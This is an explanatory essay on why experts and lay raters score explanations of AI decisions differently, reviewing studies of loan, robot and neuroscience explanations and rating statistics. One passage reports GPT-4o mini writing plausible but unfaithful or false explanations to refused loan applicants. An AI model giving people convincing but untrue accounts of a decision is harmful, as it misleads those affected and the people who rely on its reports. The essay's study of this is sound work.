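# Why Experts and Non-Experts Rate Explanations Differently, and Whom an Explanation Should Be Written For

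## What raters are asked, and the ways two groups can disagree

Banks, hospitals and research institutes have to explain results to people who did not produce them: why an AI model refused a loan, what a diagnosis means, what a study found. Researchers usually test such explanations by asking a panel to score them, often from 1 to 5. Experts and non-experts often score the same explanation differently, and the difference between their average scores is the rating gap. The gap matters in practice because developers use panel scores to choose between ways of explaining, and a panel that reads a text differently from the public can lead them to the wrong choice.

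A refused loan shows how the gap can arise. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write explanations for refused applicants from a public set of 1970s German loan records. According to one of these explanations, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the applicant's credit risk was 70%. The main reason given was the length of the loan, which was 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. The second was the low balance in her checking account, while her credit history was listed as a point in her favour.

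The applicant could reasonably give this a 5, because the wording is plain and she can act on it by asking for a shorter loan. She could also give it a 2 if she thinks a long loan is no reason to refuse anyone. A machine-learning engineer would check whether these inputs weighed most in the model and whether each pushed the decision in the direction the text gives. The engineer would also look for the model's cutoff, which was to refuse anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. Both can defend their scores, because the applicant is judging whether the letter helps her and the engineer is judging whether it describes the model.

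### Who counts as an expert

The engineer is an AI expert, someone trained in how AI models work who may know nothing about lending. A domain expert, like a loan officer here, is trained in the subject itself. A lay rater has no training in whichever of the two the study concerns, the subject or the AI system. The same physician can therefore be a domain expert when she rates a medical answer and a lay rater when she rates a chart of what drove a neural network's output.

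Studies recruit very different people as experts. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, counted as experts five people who had each published at least one paper on explainable AI, the field that builds these explanations. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten machine-learning experts with ten novices. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, recruited three mortgage professionals, two with more than twenty years of experience and one with fourteen. A claim about what experts prefer could rest on any of these panels, and there is no reason to assume that the panels would agree.

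Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, reject the idea of a single scale from novice to expert. They separate formal knowledge (theory from books), instrumental knowledge (skill with the tools) and personal knowledge (what a person has lived through). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. The loan applicant knows nothing about the model's mathematics but more than anyone else about her own finances, so if the letter misstates her account balance, she will notice an error that the engineer will miss.

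The rater and the intended reader can also be different people. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to write explanations for two intended readers, the loan officer who reviews a mortgage file and the consumer who receives the decision. Working professionals rated the officer's version. For the consumer's version, the researchers hired 110 workers through the online platform Prolific and asked them to imagine the application was theirs. These workers may know about as much as a typical applicant, but they had no stake in the decision.

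In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) treat the two positions as different measurements. Outside researchers judge "goodness" by applying a checklist to the text alone, while users report "satisfaction" after they have worked with the system. A text can pass the checklist and still leave its users dissatisfied. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue that what satisfies users depends partly on their goals and prior knowledge.

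### What the questions measure

Researchers ask raters about many qualities of an explanation. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) collected more than two dozen names for these qualities from earlier work in *Rubrik's Cube*, and found that studies of fluency, for example, almost never defined the word for raters. Six qualities matter most for comparing experts with lay raters.

Ease of understanding is how little effort a reader needs to understand the text. Usefulness is whether the text helps the reader do something, such as reapply with a better chance of success. Coherence is whether the parts of the text fit together. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social science research, reports that people also judge an explanation by how well it coheres with what they already believe. In this second sense, the same text can be coherent to a lay rater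 and incoherent to an expert, because they start from different beliefs.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their questionnaire has separate items on understanding, detail, completeness, usefulness and trust, so two groups can reach similar total scores while answering the items differently. Abarca and colleagues gave an eight-item version to their twenty participants. Novices agreed most readily that the explanations were useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts complained that they were incomplete and lacked detail. Novices were more positive overall, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

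The remaining two qualities are plausibility, which is how believable an explanation seems to its reader, and factual correctness, which is whether it is true of the data and facts it describes. Both differ from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes what really produced the model's output. The German loan records illustrate the difference. Some files list the applicant's credit history as "critical", and the model that Van den Bulck and colleagues trained counted this entry in the applicant's favour. Suppose the letter reads, "Your credit history is critical, and this counted against you." Almost anyone would believe it, so it is plausible. The file does list the history as "critical", so the fact it cites is correct. But the entry actually helped the applicant, so the letter is unfaithful. The faithful explanation, that a critical history helped, would seem absurd to most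 applicants.

GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, made such errors in practice. It never correctly described this entry or two others that sounded bad but counted in the applicant's favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described the three entries correctly 80 to 94% of the time. GPT-4o mini also got plain facts wrong. In a second data set, it told employees who had job offers from other firms that they "have had limited external offers".

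Raters who see only the text cannot score faithfulness. Schuff and colleagues point out that if the same explanation were paired with a system that reaches its decisions differently, it would be just as convincing but no longer faithful. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked their raters whether an explanation gave insight into the decision, and they note that the answers measure opinion. They tested faithfulness separately, by switching off the parts of the network that readers had identified with the help of the explanation and checking whether the output changed. Even tests like that are indirect, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning itself, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests can give different results.

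Ratings are a poor check on factual correctness too. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people most liked the explanations from a version whose stated user preferences and system functions could not have been correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given for it.

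### The forms an explanation takes

The studies compare five main forms, and all of them can explain the same refused loan.

- Feature importance gives each input a number for its weight in the decision. SHAP, the most widely used method, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. In an example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a credit score of 580 gets −0.35, an income of $28,000 gets −0.25 and length of employment gets +0.10.
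- A counterfactual names a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used the three applicants most like the current one.
- A template explanation puts the system's output into fixed sentences, along the lines of "The main reason was your [credit score]."
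- Free text is prose that a language model composes for the case, like the letter about the 48-month loan.

Raw SHAP numbers are hard to interpret for a lay reader, who cannot tell whether 0.35 is a lot. The sign can also be confusing. In the example above, a minus counts against the applicant, but in a model that predicts default, a plus does.

Free text solves that problem but can be hard to verify. A researcher can check a language model's description of SHAP results against the numbers, but has no such record to check when the model explains its own answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that the model has no direct access to its own reasoning.

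### Three ways to disagree

Most comparisons set a new explanation beside a simpler or older one, the baseline explanation. Two groups and two texts make four averages, and the groups can disagree in three ways. One group may score everything lower. One group may see a larger difference between the texts. Or the groups may put the texts in opposite order, which is a reversal. A single quantity, the difference in differences, helps to tell these apart:

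D = (expert new − expert baseline) − (lay new − lay baseline)

All the numbers in this table are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Disagreement | Expert baseline | Expert new | Lay baseline | Lay new | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts score everything lower | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Experts see a larger difference | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Reversal | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2 |

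In the top row, experts rate both texts 0.7 points lower than non-experts do, and D is zero. D is zero for any uniform shift, because if experts take c points off every score, their improvement is (new − c) − (baseline − c), and c cancels out. In these cases, a developer would pick the same text using either panel.

When experts see a larger difference, both panels still prefer the new explanation, but the improvement is two and a half times as large in the experts' ratings. In a reversal, the choice of panel determines which text gets the higher rating. D is 1.2 in both cases, so detecting a reversal requires checking whether the two brackets have different signs.

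D also doesn't show which text the groups disagree about. It can also be written as the gap between the groups' ratings of the new explanation minus the gap between their ratings of the baseline. In the middle row that is 0.2 − (−1.0), so the groups nearly agree about the new text, and almost all of D comes from experts rating the baseline lower than non-experts do. D is noisy too, because it combines the errors of four averages. If those errors are independent and equal in size, its standard error is twice that of any one average, which is a lot for panels of five.

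Many studies lack the data needed to calculate a meaningful D. Abarca and colleagues had no baseline explanation, so their data can show that experts were harsher but not whether experts would prefer a different text. Cheng and colleagues had a baseline, an untuned version of their model, but they gave professionals and consumers different texts and different questions. With the new model, professionals' scores for "explainability" rose by 1.2 points and consumers' scores for "clarity" rose by 0.4. The 0.8-point difference between these increases is therefore not a meaningful value of D.

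### Ranking, and agreement within a group

Some studies ask raters to rank the texts or pick one instead of scoring each. Ranking removes differences in harshness, because a severe rater and a generous one can produce the same order, but it also removes the size of a preference. Of the three disagreements in the table, only the reversal would still appear. The recommender study, which compared human raters with language models acting as raters, shows how much scoring and ranking can differ. The baseline was the only explanation whose average scores clearly differed between the two groups, but it was also the only one they ranked in the same place.

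A gap between groups means little if raters within each group disagree widely. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would if they scored at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0.5 when they disagree half as much as they would by chance, 0 when they disagree as much as they would by chance, and negative when they disagree more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that the measure works for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items of a questionnaire correlate.

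What counts as a good value is partly convention. Wojciechowski and colleagues report 0.53. The guidelines in *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), the paper for a statistics package, call that "moderate" agreement, but it is below 0.667, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. A low value can mislead. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) describes a set of translations with an alpha of only 0.35, although by ordinary standards the translators agreed acceptably well.

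The 0.53 is a single alpha for a panel of five experts and five lay raters. If one group is uniformly harsher, an alpha computed on the pooled scores goes down even when all ten people rank the texts in the same order. A study of the gap between expert and lay ratings therefore needs a separate alpha for each group.

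## Which group marks down the baseline explanation

Three studies asked people with and without AI training to judge a baseline explanation and a better one. In each study, the two groups nearly agreed about the better text and differed mostly over the baseline. AI students marked the baseline down when it gave no reason for what the system had done, while laypeople marked it down when it was correct but stiff or technical. The AI systems in all three studies are now obsolete, so the results are evidence about readers, not about how well current models explain things.

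### Three robots that moved alike

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked participants to imagine that they were space explorers stuck under a protective dome on another planet. They had to rely on robots to fetch food from a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched six videos in which three robots succeeded or failed at this task. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text that appeared as they went.

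One robot explained its moves in everyday language, like a person thinking aloud. A second only stated each move, in fixed sentences such as "I will move right". The third printed only numbers.

These numbers were Q-values. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a Q-value is its current estimate of the future reward it can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. After training, the program takes the action with the highest Q-value, so if moving right has a value of 0.6 and moving left has 0.2, it moves right. The numbers therefore determined what all three robots did, but they don't show why moving right is worth more than moving left, because the program doesn't record the reasons. Ehsan and colleagues also didn't tell participants that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action.

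A translation network, a forerunner of today's language models, wrote the reasons to sound like a human doing the same task. They were plausible, but they did not show the calculation behind the move. That calculation was in the numbers, in a form that almost nobody could read.

The group with AI training was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. They had already taken exams on this type of learning, but they were AI experts only in a loose sense. The other group was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-question test, the students averaged 4.7 correct answers and the workers 0.9. All participants were 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education. Ehsan and colleagues first posted the study in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

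Each participant ranked the three robots, without ties, on five measures: how understandable the explanations were, confidence in the robot's ability, its intelligence, its friendliness, and willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that stated its moves on all five measures (p < 0.001 for each). The workers did so only on friendliness. They showed no clear preference between the two on the other four, although the second-chance result came fairly close (p = 0.083), and a larger group might have shown a preference there.

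Ehsan and colleagues then compared the groups directly, using odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the workers' odds of ranking a robot higher rather than lower were twice the students' odds. A ratio below 1 means the students ranked the robot higher than the workers did. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Ranked on | Gave reasons | Stated its moves | Printed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.86 | 1.99* | 0.47* |
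| Understandability | 0.66 | 3.09* | 0.11* |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 2.00* | 0.49* |
| Intelligence | 0.72 | 1.96* | 0.65 |
| Friendliness | 0.28 | 2.83* | 0.44 |
| Second chance | 1.37 | 1.97* | 0.38* |

The workers and students ranked the two baselines differently, but they did not differ reliably on the robot that gave reasons. The workers ranked the robot that stated its moves higher than the students did on every quality. The students were more favourable to the robot that printed numbers, and their overall odds of giving it a higher place were 2.15 times those of the workers (1 ÷ 0.465). With both groups pooled, the robot that gave reasons came first, the one that stated its moves second and the one that printed numbers last.

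### Why they ranked the robots as they did

Participants had to justify every ranking in writing. Many students thought that stating a move explained nothing. One complained that the robot "gave no explanation", whereas the numbers were at least mathematical results. Another wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things". Students with this view expected the numbers to help them find the fault if the robot failed, even though they could not yet make sense of them.

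The workers instead wanted the text to confirm that the robot was doing what it said it was doing. Several were reassured when the robot announced a move to the right and then moved right, even though it gave no reason, because this showed it was behaving normally. They also took the brevity of the text as a sign of competence.

Both groups overrated the numbers. The students found stated moves easier to understand than numbers (p = 0.002), yet judged the robot that printed numbers more intelligent (p = 0.011). Intelligence was the only quality on which numbers beat stated moves in either group. Students said they took the numbers as a sign of a formula, and a formula as a sign of logic. Most could not interpret the numbers. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest one, and even fewer guessed what the numbers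 measured.

The workers reached a similar view for different reasons. They ranked the numbers last on every other quality but had no preference among the three robots on intelligence. Some took the numbers as a sign of precision, and one considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

All three robots ran the same algorithm, so the numbers were no evidence of greater intelligence. The students' training in AI did not stop them from treating the numbers as such evidence and may have encouraged it, much as irrelevant neuroscience can make an explanation of behaviour more convincing. It is therefore hard to treat their rankings as correct. They were right that stating a move gives no reason for it, but many of them preferred numbers in which they could see no reason either.

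The robot that gave reasons also had the advantage of a personality. It made jokes ("I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"), and people in both groups wrote that they liked it and wanted it to succeed. Friendliness was the only quality on which the workers clearly preferred it to the robot that stated its moves, and the jokes alone could explain that preference.

### What a forced ranking hides

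It is tempting to read the table as showing that students marked down stated moves. The rankings can't establish this, because the three places always add up to six. If the groups give one robot the same average place, any difference in the second robot's place must be matched by an equal and opposite difference in the third's:

(difference for reasons) + (difference for stated moves) + (difference for numbers) = 0

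The first term was close to zero, so the students' lower ranking of stated moves is largely the same result as their higher ranking of numbers.

In an invented example, a student and a worker both give the reasons 9 out of 10 and the stated moves 5, but the student gives the numbers 6 and the worker gives them 2. The stated moves then rank third for the student and second for the worker, even though both gave them the same score.

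The comparison within each group has a related problem. This student ranks the reasons and the stated moves two places apart, and the worker ranks them one place apart. Ehsan and colleagues used a test based on these ranks, so part of the students' clearer preference for reasons could come from ranking the numbers between the reasons and the stated moves.

The understandability rankings best avoid this problem. Here the students, like the workers, ranked numbers below stated moves, so numbers usually did not fall between stated moves and reasons. The students still clearly preferred reasons to stated moves (p < 0.001), but the workers did not (p = 0.187). The comparison is imperfect because the students' odds of ranking numbers higher were almost nine times the workers' odds, so some students must have placed numbers between the two. Together with the written comments, it is still the best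 evidence in the study that the students marked down an explanation without a reason.

Ranking is useful because raters can agree more about which explanations are better than about how good each one is. This happened in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), where seven specialists, most of them control engineers, rated explanations of an automatic control system. A study that collected scores and allowed ties would still record the order, and would also show which text a group had marked down.

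### Correct answers in stiff language

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) collected scores in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier experiment in which people had questioned a system about a loan decision or a prediction of diabetes risk, and the system had replied with template explanations. They then had a GPT model answer the same questions from the same information and told it not to invent anything. They name the model as GPT-4.1 in one passage and GPT-4o in another, and OpenAI has since replaced both.

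The exchanges covered feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and background knowledge about loans or diabetes, with five on each topic. The raters were nine AI experts from universities and industry, and 11 laypeople whom the researchers knew personally. They scored both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They had instructions to mark as incorrect any claim that went beyond the information on the screen, however plausible it seemed.

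The last column is D, the difference in differences, with the template explanation as the baseline.

| Quality | AI experts, template | AI experts, GPT | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, GPT | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 | −0.30 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 | −0.22 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 | −0.19 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 | −0.92 |

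The lay raters gave lower averages than the experts in every comparison. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, beginners gave explanations of neural networks the highest scores and experts the lowest on every measure, and for one of the two systems the gap averaged 0.65 points. Either group can evidently be the stricter one, so D is a better guide here than the raw averages.

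On usefulness, D is (4.194 − 2.936) − (3.936 − 2.493) = 1.258 − 1.443, or about −0.19. Both groups found the GPT answers much more useful, and the difference in ratings was only slightly larger among laypeople. A developer would choose the GPT answers using either group's ratings of usefulness, coherence or plausibility.

Factual correctness is different. The experts scored the GPT answers 0.724 points below the templates, and the laypeople scored them 0.200 points above, so D is −0.724 − 0.200 = −0.924. Nearly all of D comes from the templates, which the experts rated 0.95 points higher than the laypeople did. The two groups gave the GPT answers almost the same score, 3.82 from experts and 3.79 from laypeople, so the averages don't fit well with the idea that the experts noticed errors in the GPT answers and the laypeople did not. Feustel and colleagues had predicted that experts would rate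 the GPT answers as less correct than laypeople would, but over the whole set of exchanges they did not.

The more pressing question is why laypeople rated the correct templates only 3.59 for correctness. Feustel and colleagues concede that the templates were sometimes "quite technical" and less polished than the GPT answers. Perhaps the laypeople disliked the wording and let that affect their judgement of the facts, or perhaps they couldn't tell whether either answer was correct and gave both a middling score. The second explanation fits the numbers at least as well, since the laypeople's two averages are only 0.2 points apart.

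That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Feustel and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that lay raters considered the GPT answers more accurate. Experts rated the templates as more correct, but laypeople showed no clear preference, so the data don't show that the two groups have opposite preferences on correctness.

Agreement within the groups was also poor. For correctness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.018 among the experts and 0.036 among the laypeople, about what random scoring would produce. Feustel and colleagues calculated these values from only the three raters who agreed most in each group, so the full panels probably agreed even less. For usefulness, the same method gave 0.56 among the experts and 0.42 among the laypeople. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost all the scores are high, as the experts' scores for the templates were, because there is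 then little variation for raters to agree about. The experts' high average for the templates may therefore be sound, but scores with so little agreement are a poor guide to which answers contained mistakes.

The experts objected most clearly to GPT's feature-importance answers, which they rated 2.35 for correctness, against 4.55 for the templates. The cause was a chart that the researchers had simplified for lay users by flipping its axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The GPT model received a text description of this chart but sometimes followed the usual convention and reported the effects the wrong way round. These errors were serious for anyone trying to learn what had counted against them. Even the laypeople leaned towards the templates, rating them 3.91 against 3.29 for the GPT versions (p = 0.093).

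This one type of explanation accounts for much of the gap between the experts' ratings of the templates and of the GPT answers. Only 20 of their 125 ratings of GPT answers were for this type, but without this type the gap shrinks from 0.72 points to 0.44.

The study also had technical faults: some raters never saw the feature-importance charts, and a faulty form let raters skip questions. Only three experts and four laypeople rated all 20 exchanges, so the researchers brought in extra raters to fill the gaps. The significance tests treat every rating as independent, although each person gave many ratings, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The evidence that laypeople liked the templates less than the experts did is still fairly convincing, because the difference appeared on all four qualities.

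### The same number in two notations

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways for a robot to explain its behaviour. A robot looking for a table was asked why it had moved to the right. It replied either that the move had "a Q-value of 0.621" or that it had "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table".

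Both answers can come from the same number. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability of success from the Q-value Q and the total reward R for finishing the task:

P ≈ ½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, limited to values between 0 and 1

With Q = 0.621 and R = 1, the logarithm is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897. The percentage adds no information about the robot's estimate, but it uses a familiar unit, and the sentence around it includes the goal, which the technical version leaves out.

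Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 workers on Mechanical Turk and discarded the roughly 20% who finished in under five minutes, which left 183. Each worker saw eight situations involving simulated and real robots. For each situation, they rated one explanation, with the wording chosen at random, from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). The "experts" were the 22 people who rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 8 or more out of 10, and the non-experts were the 84 who rated theirs at 2 or less.

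Some explanations answered a direct question about the robot's move. Others explained why it had not done something else, and gave the figures for both actions.

| Explanation | Non-experts | Self-rated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, one action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-values, two actions compared | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, one action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probabilities, two actions compared | 7.88 | 8.15 |

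The largest gap, between 1.38 and 7.41, covers only technical answers about a single action. For all technical explanations together, the averages were 1.94 and 7.33. That difference of 5.4 points on an 11-point scale is still very large, equivalent to about 2.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For the probability explanations, the gap was only 0.8 points (7.56 and 8.36).

With the technical explanation as the baseline, D is (8.36 − 7.33) − (7.56 − 1.94) = 1.03 − 5.62 = −4.59. Almost all of this comes from the difference in how the two groups rated the baseline, as with correctness in the study by Feustel and colleagues. Both groups preferred probabilities, so this isn't a reversal. Cruz and colleagues write at one point that the experts preferred technical explanations, but their own averages contradict this.

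The result for non-experts looks solid. The 84 non-experts found a Q-value nearly useless and a probability quite useful, and the difference was more than half the length of the scale. The result for experts is shakier. Nobody tested their knowledge, and only 33 of the 183 workers reported any professional experience with machine learning. All four of the experts' averages fall between 7 and 9, which is what one would expect from people who give high scores generously, both to their own expertise and to a robot's explanations. Cruz and colleagues also did not test the difference between the groups, only whether the scores for each explanation differed from the midpoint of the scale.

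There is another reason to doubt the experts. The robot chooses by comparing Q-values, so a single value such as 0.621 means very little. An expert should therefore find a comparison of two actions more useful, but the self-rated experts scored the comparison slightly lower, while the non-experts scored it higher. Like the AI students, these experts may have rated the numbers highly because they looked technical.

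More recent work supports the claim about non-experts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people from Prolific seven technical charts, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the explanation to 3.96 with it. The less often people used tools for explaining AI models, the lower their ratings were (r = 0.38 between use and rating) and the more they gained from the text (r = −0.23 between use and gain). However, more frequent use of AI in general was associated with larger gains in trust from the text.

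These results only partly fit the older studies. Some of the extra gain may arise because people who start low have more room to rise. Also, 59% of the participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, so Truss and colleagues were comparing people with different degrees of familiarity, not experts with laypeople. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), where the baseline was a bare SHAP chart, laypeople again gained most from added text, while doctors saw little difference between a generic text and one fitted to the case, but that study had only seven participants.

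### How far three studies carry the pattern

People with AI training tend to mark down a baseline explanation that gives no reason, while laypeople tend to mark down one that is correct but stiff or technical. Laypeople scored templates lower than AI experts did on four qualities, found Q-values close to useless, and ranked a robot that printed numbers last on four qualities out of five. Some of these panels were small or informal, but their results agree.

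The claim about trained people depends on one study, which used students as experts and a forced ranking. The results of Cruz and colleagues suggest another explanation for it. If laypeople dislike Q-values as much as those results indicate, they would have ranked the robot that printed numbers last. The robot that stated its moves would then have risen in their rankings without anyone thinking better or worse of it. The students' comments and their rankings on understandability count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

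The two patterns don't seem to come from a single tendency to mark down any text in which the reader can't find a reason. That tendency might explain different reactions to "Because it has a Q-value of 0.621", which is a reason to an engineer and gibberish to most other people. But the workers in the study by Ehsan and colleagues got no reason from the robot that stated its moves, and most of them didn't seem to mind. The templates did give reasons, and laypeople still rated them lower than the experts did.

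A direct test would have both groups separately score the same three texts: one without a reason, one correct but stiff, and one that is clear and gives reasons. None of the three studies did this or recruited domain experts as a group. The AI experts who judged answers about diabetes were not physicians, and those who judged answers about loans were not loan officers. A physician reading a stiff but accurate answer about diabetes might forgive the wording, as the AI experts did, or might object to things that neither group noticed.

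## The view that experts catch faults lay raters miss

An expert who objects to a text that other readers accept may have found a mistake in it, which is the most natural explanation of the rating gap. Experts can check each claim against what they know, but lay raters can't, so they go by features such as how smoothly the text reads, how long it is and how technical it sounds. A writer can change all of these without making the content more accurate.

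If this view is right, lay approval is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Approval is evidence of correctness only if raters approve correct explanations more often than incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of laypeople would approve a correct explanation and 80% would approve an incorrect one. Their approval is then no evidence of correctness, however many of them are asked. If 80% of experts would approve the correct explanation but only 20% would approve the incorrect one, a single expert's approval of an explanation quadruples the odds that it is correct.

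The view would also explain why laypeople in the study by Feustel and colleagues gave correct but stiff templates a middling score for correctness.

Experiments on what people like in an explanation support the claim about cues. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) reviews several of them. People prefer explanations that are longer and that list more causes. They also like an explanation better if it names the phenomenon, even when the name adds nothing. In one experiment, bogus mathematics raised people's ratings of abstracts about biology and social science. These preferences make some sense, since a longer explanation often does contain more, but they are easy to exploit.

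### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known test of whether experts see through such cues is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described psychological findings to people and asked them to rate how satisfying they found an explanation of each one, from −3 to 3.

One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, was circular because it only restated the finding.

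Each explanation also came in a version with added neuroscience. In this example, the addition was a claim that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Even if true, this doesn't explain the mistake, and expert neuroscientists agreed that the additions explained nothing.

The raters were 81 novices, 22 students from a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Among the novices, however, adding neuroscience raised the average rating for circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and hardly changed the average for good ones (0.86 without it, 0.90 with it), so the difference between the two shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. The students also rated circular explanations higher when they contained neuroscience.

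As this view predicts, the experts did not rate explanations higher when irrelevant neuroscience was added. They even rated good explanations lower, apparently because they saw the irrelevant sentence as a fault in an otherwise sound text.

### A larger replication

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 participants, who gave 1,624 ratings. Participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to 84 people with a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Most rated one explanation of each of the four kinds.

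Before collecting the data, Väth and colleagues registered their predictions that neuroscience would sway experts less than lay raters and that experts would separate good explanations from circular ones more sharply.

The data supported the prediction about neuroscience (p < 0.001). In the statistical model, adding neuroscience changes the log-odds of a higher rating by

0.326 − 0.446 × z

where z is a participant's level of expertise, in standard deviations above the average. For someone without a high-school diploma, z is −1.53 and the result is about 1.01, so neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7. For someone with a degree in natural science, the multiplier was about 1.1, which is almost no effect. For postdocs and professors it was about 0.6, so neuroscience lowered their ratings. The model fits one straight line through all six levels of expertise, which makes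 the figures for the two ends approximate.

The prediction about good and circular explanations failed. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and this gap did not differ significantly with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave a circular explanation 2 or 3 points. The experts resisted the decoration, but the results don't show that they were better than other people at recognising circular explanations.

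The experts may still have been better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Väth and colleagues recruited far fewer than the 1,000 participants they had planned, and each expert saw at most two circular explanations. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as they did between good and circular explanations, which makes a moderate advantage hard to detect. Väth and colleagues cite *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019), in which experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That difference of 2.2 points is about three times the one in the replication.

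Väth and colleagues also had data collected between 2008 and 2022 in a lecture course for biology and biochemistry undergraduates, where 887 students each rated one version of the explanation of the curse of knowledge. The table compares their average ratings with those of the novices in the original study, who rated all 18 findings.

| Explanation | Novices, 2008 (−3 to 3) | Biology and biochemistry students (−2 to 2) |
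|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Good, with neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.73 | −0.04 |
| Circular, with neuroscience | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered these students' ratings of the good explanation by 0.55 points, much as it had lowered the experts' ratings in 2008. The students were not neuroscientists, so some general training in science may be enough to make people resist neuroscience that adds nothing to an explanation. But the result comes from one item, and the preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 ratings. The student group in the 2008 study had 22 members.

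### What the critics doubted

The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, admired the 2008 study but thought it supported only modest conclusions. The versions with neuroscience were longer and seemed to offer two explanations instead of one. Readers might have liked any extra material, so Neuroskeptic suggested adding a version padded with more psychology.

Later research answered part of this. According to Väth and colleagues, several experiments have shown that length alone doesn't produce the effect. In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor added irrelevant terms from the next more basic science to explanations in several fields, such as chemistry terms to a biology explanation. Ratings rose across the sciences, though somewhat more when neuroscience was added to a psychology explanation, so Neuroskeptic was right to suspect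 that the effect isn't limited to neuroscience. This is consistent with the view that experts catch faults, which only requires that laypeople give credit for something irrelevant.

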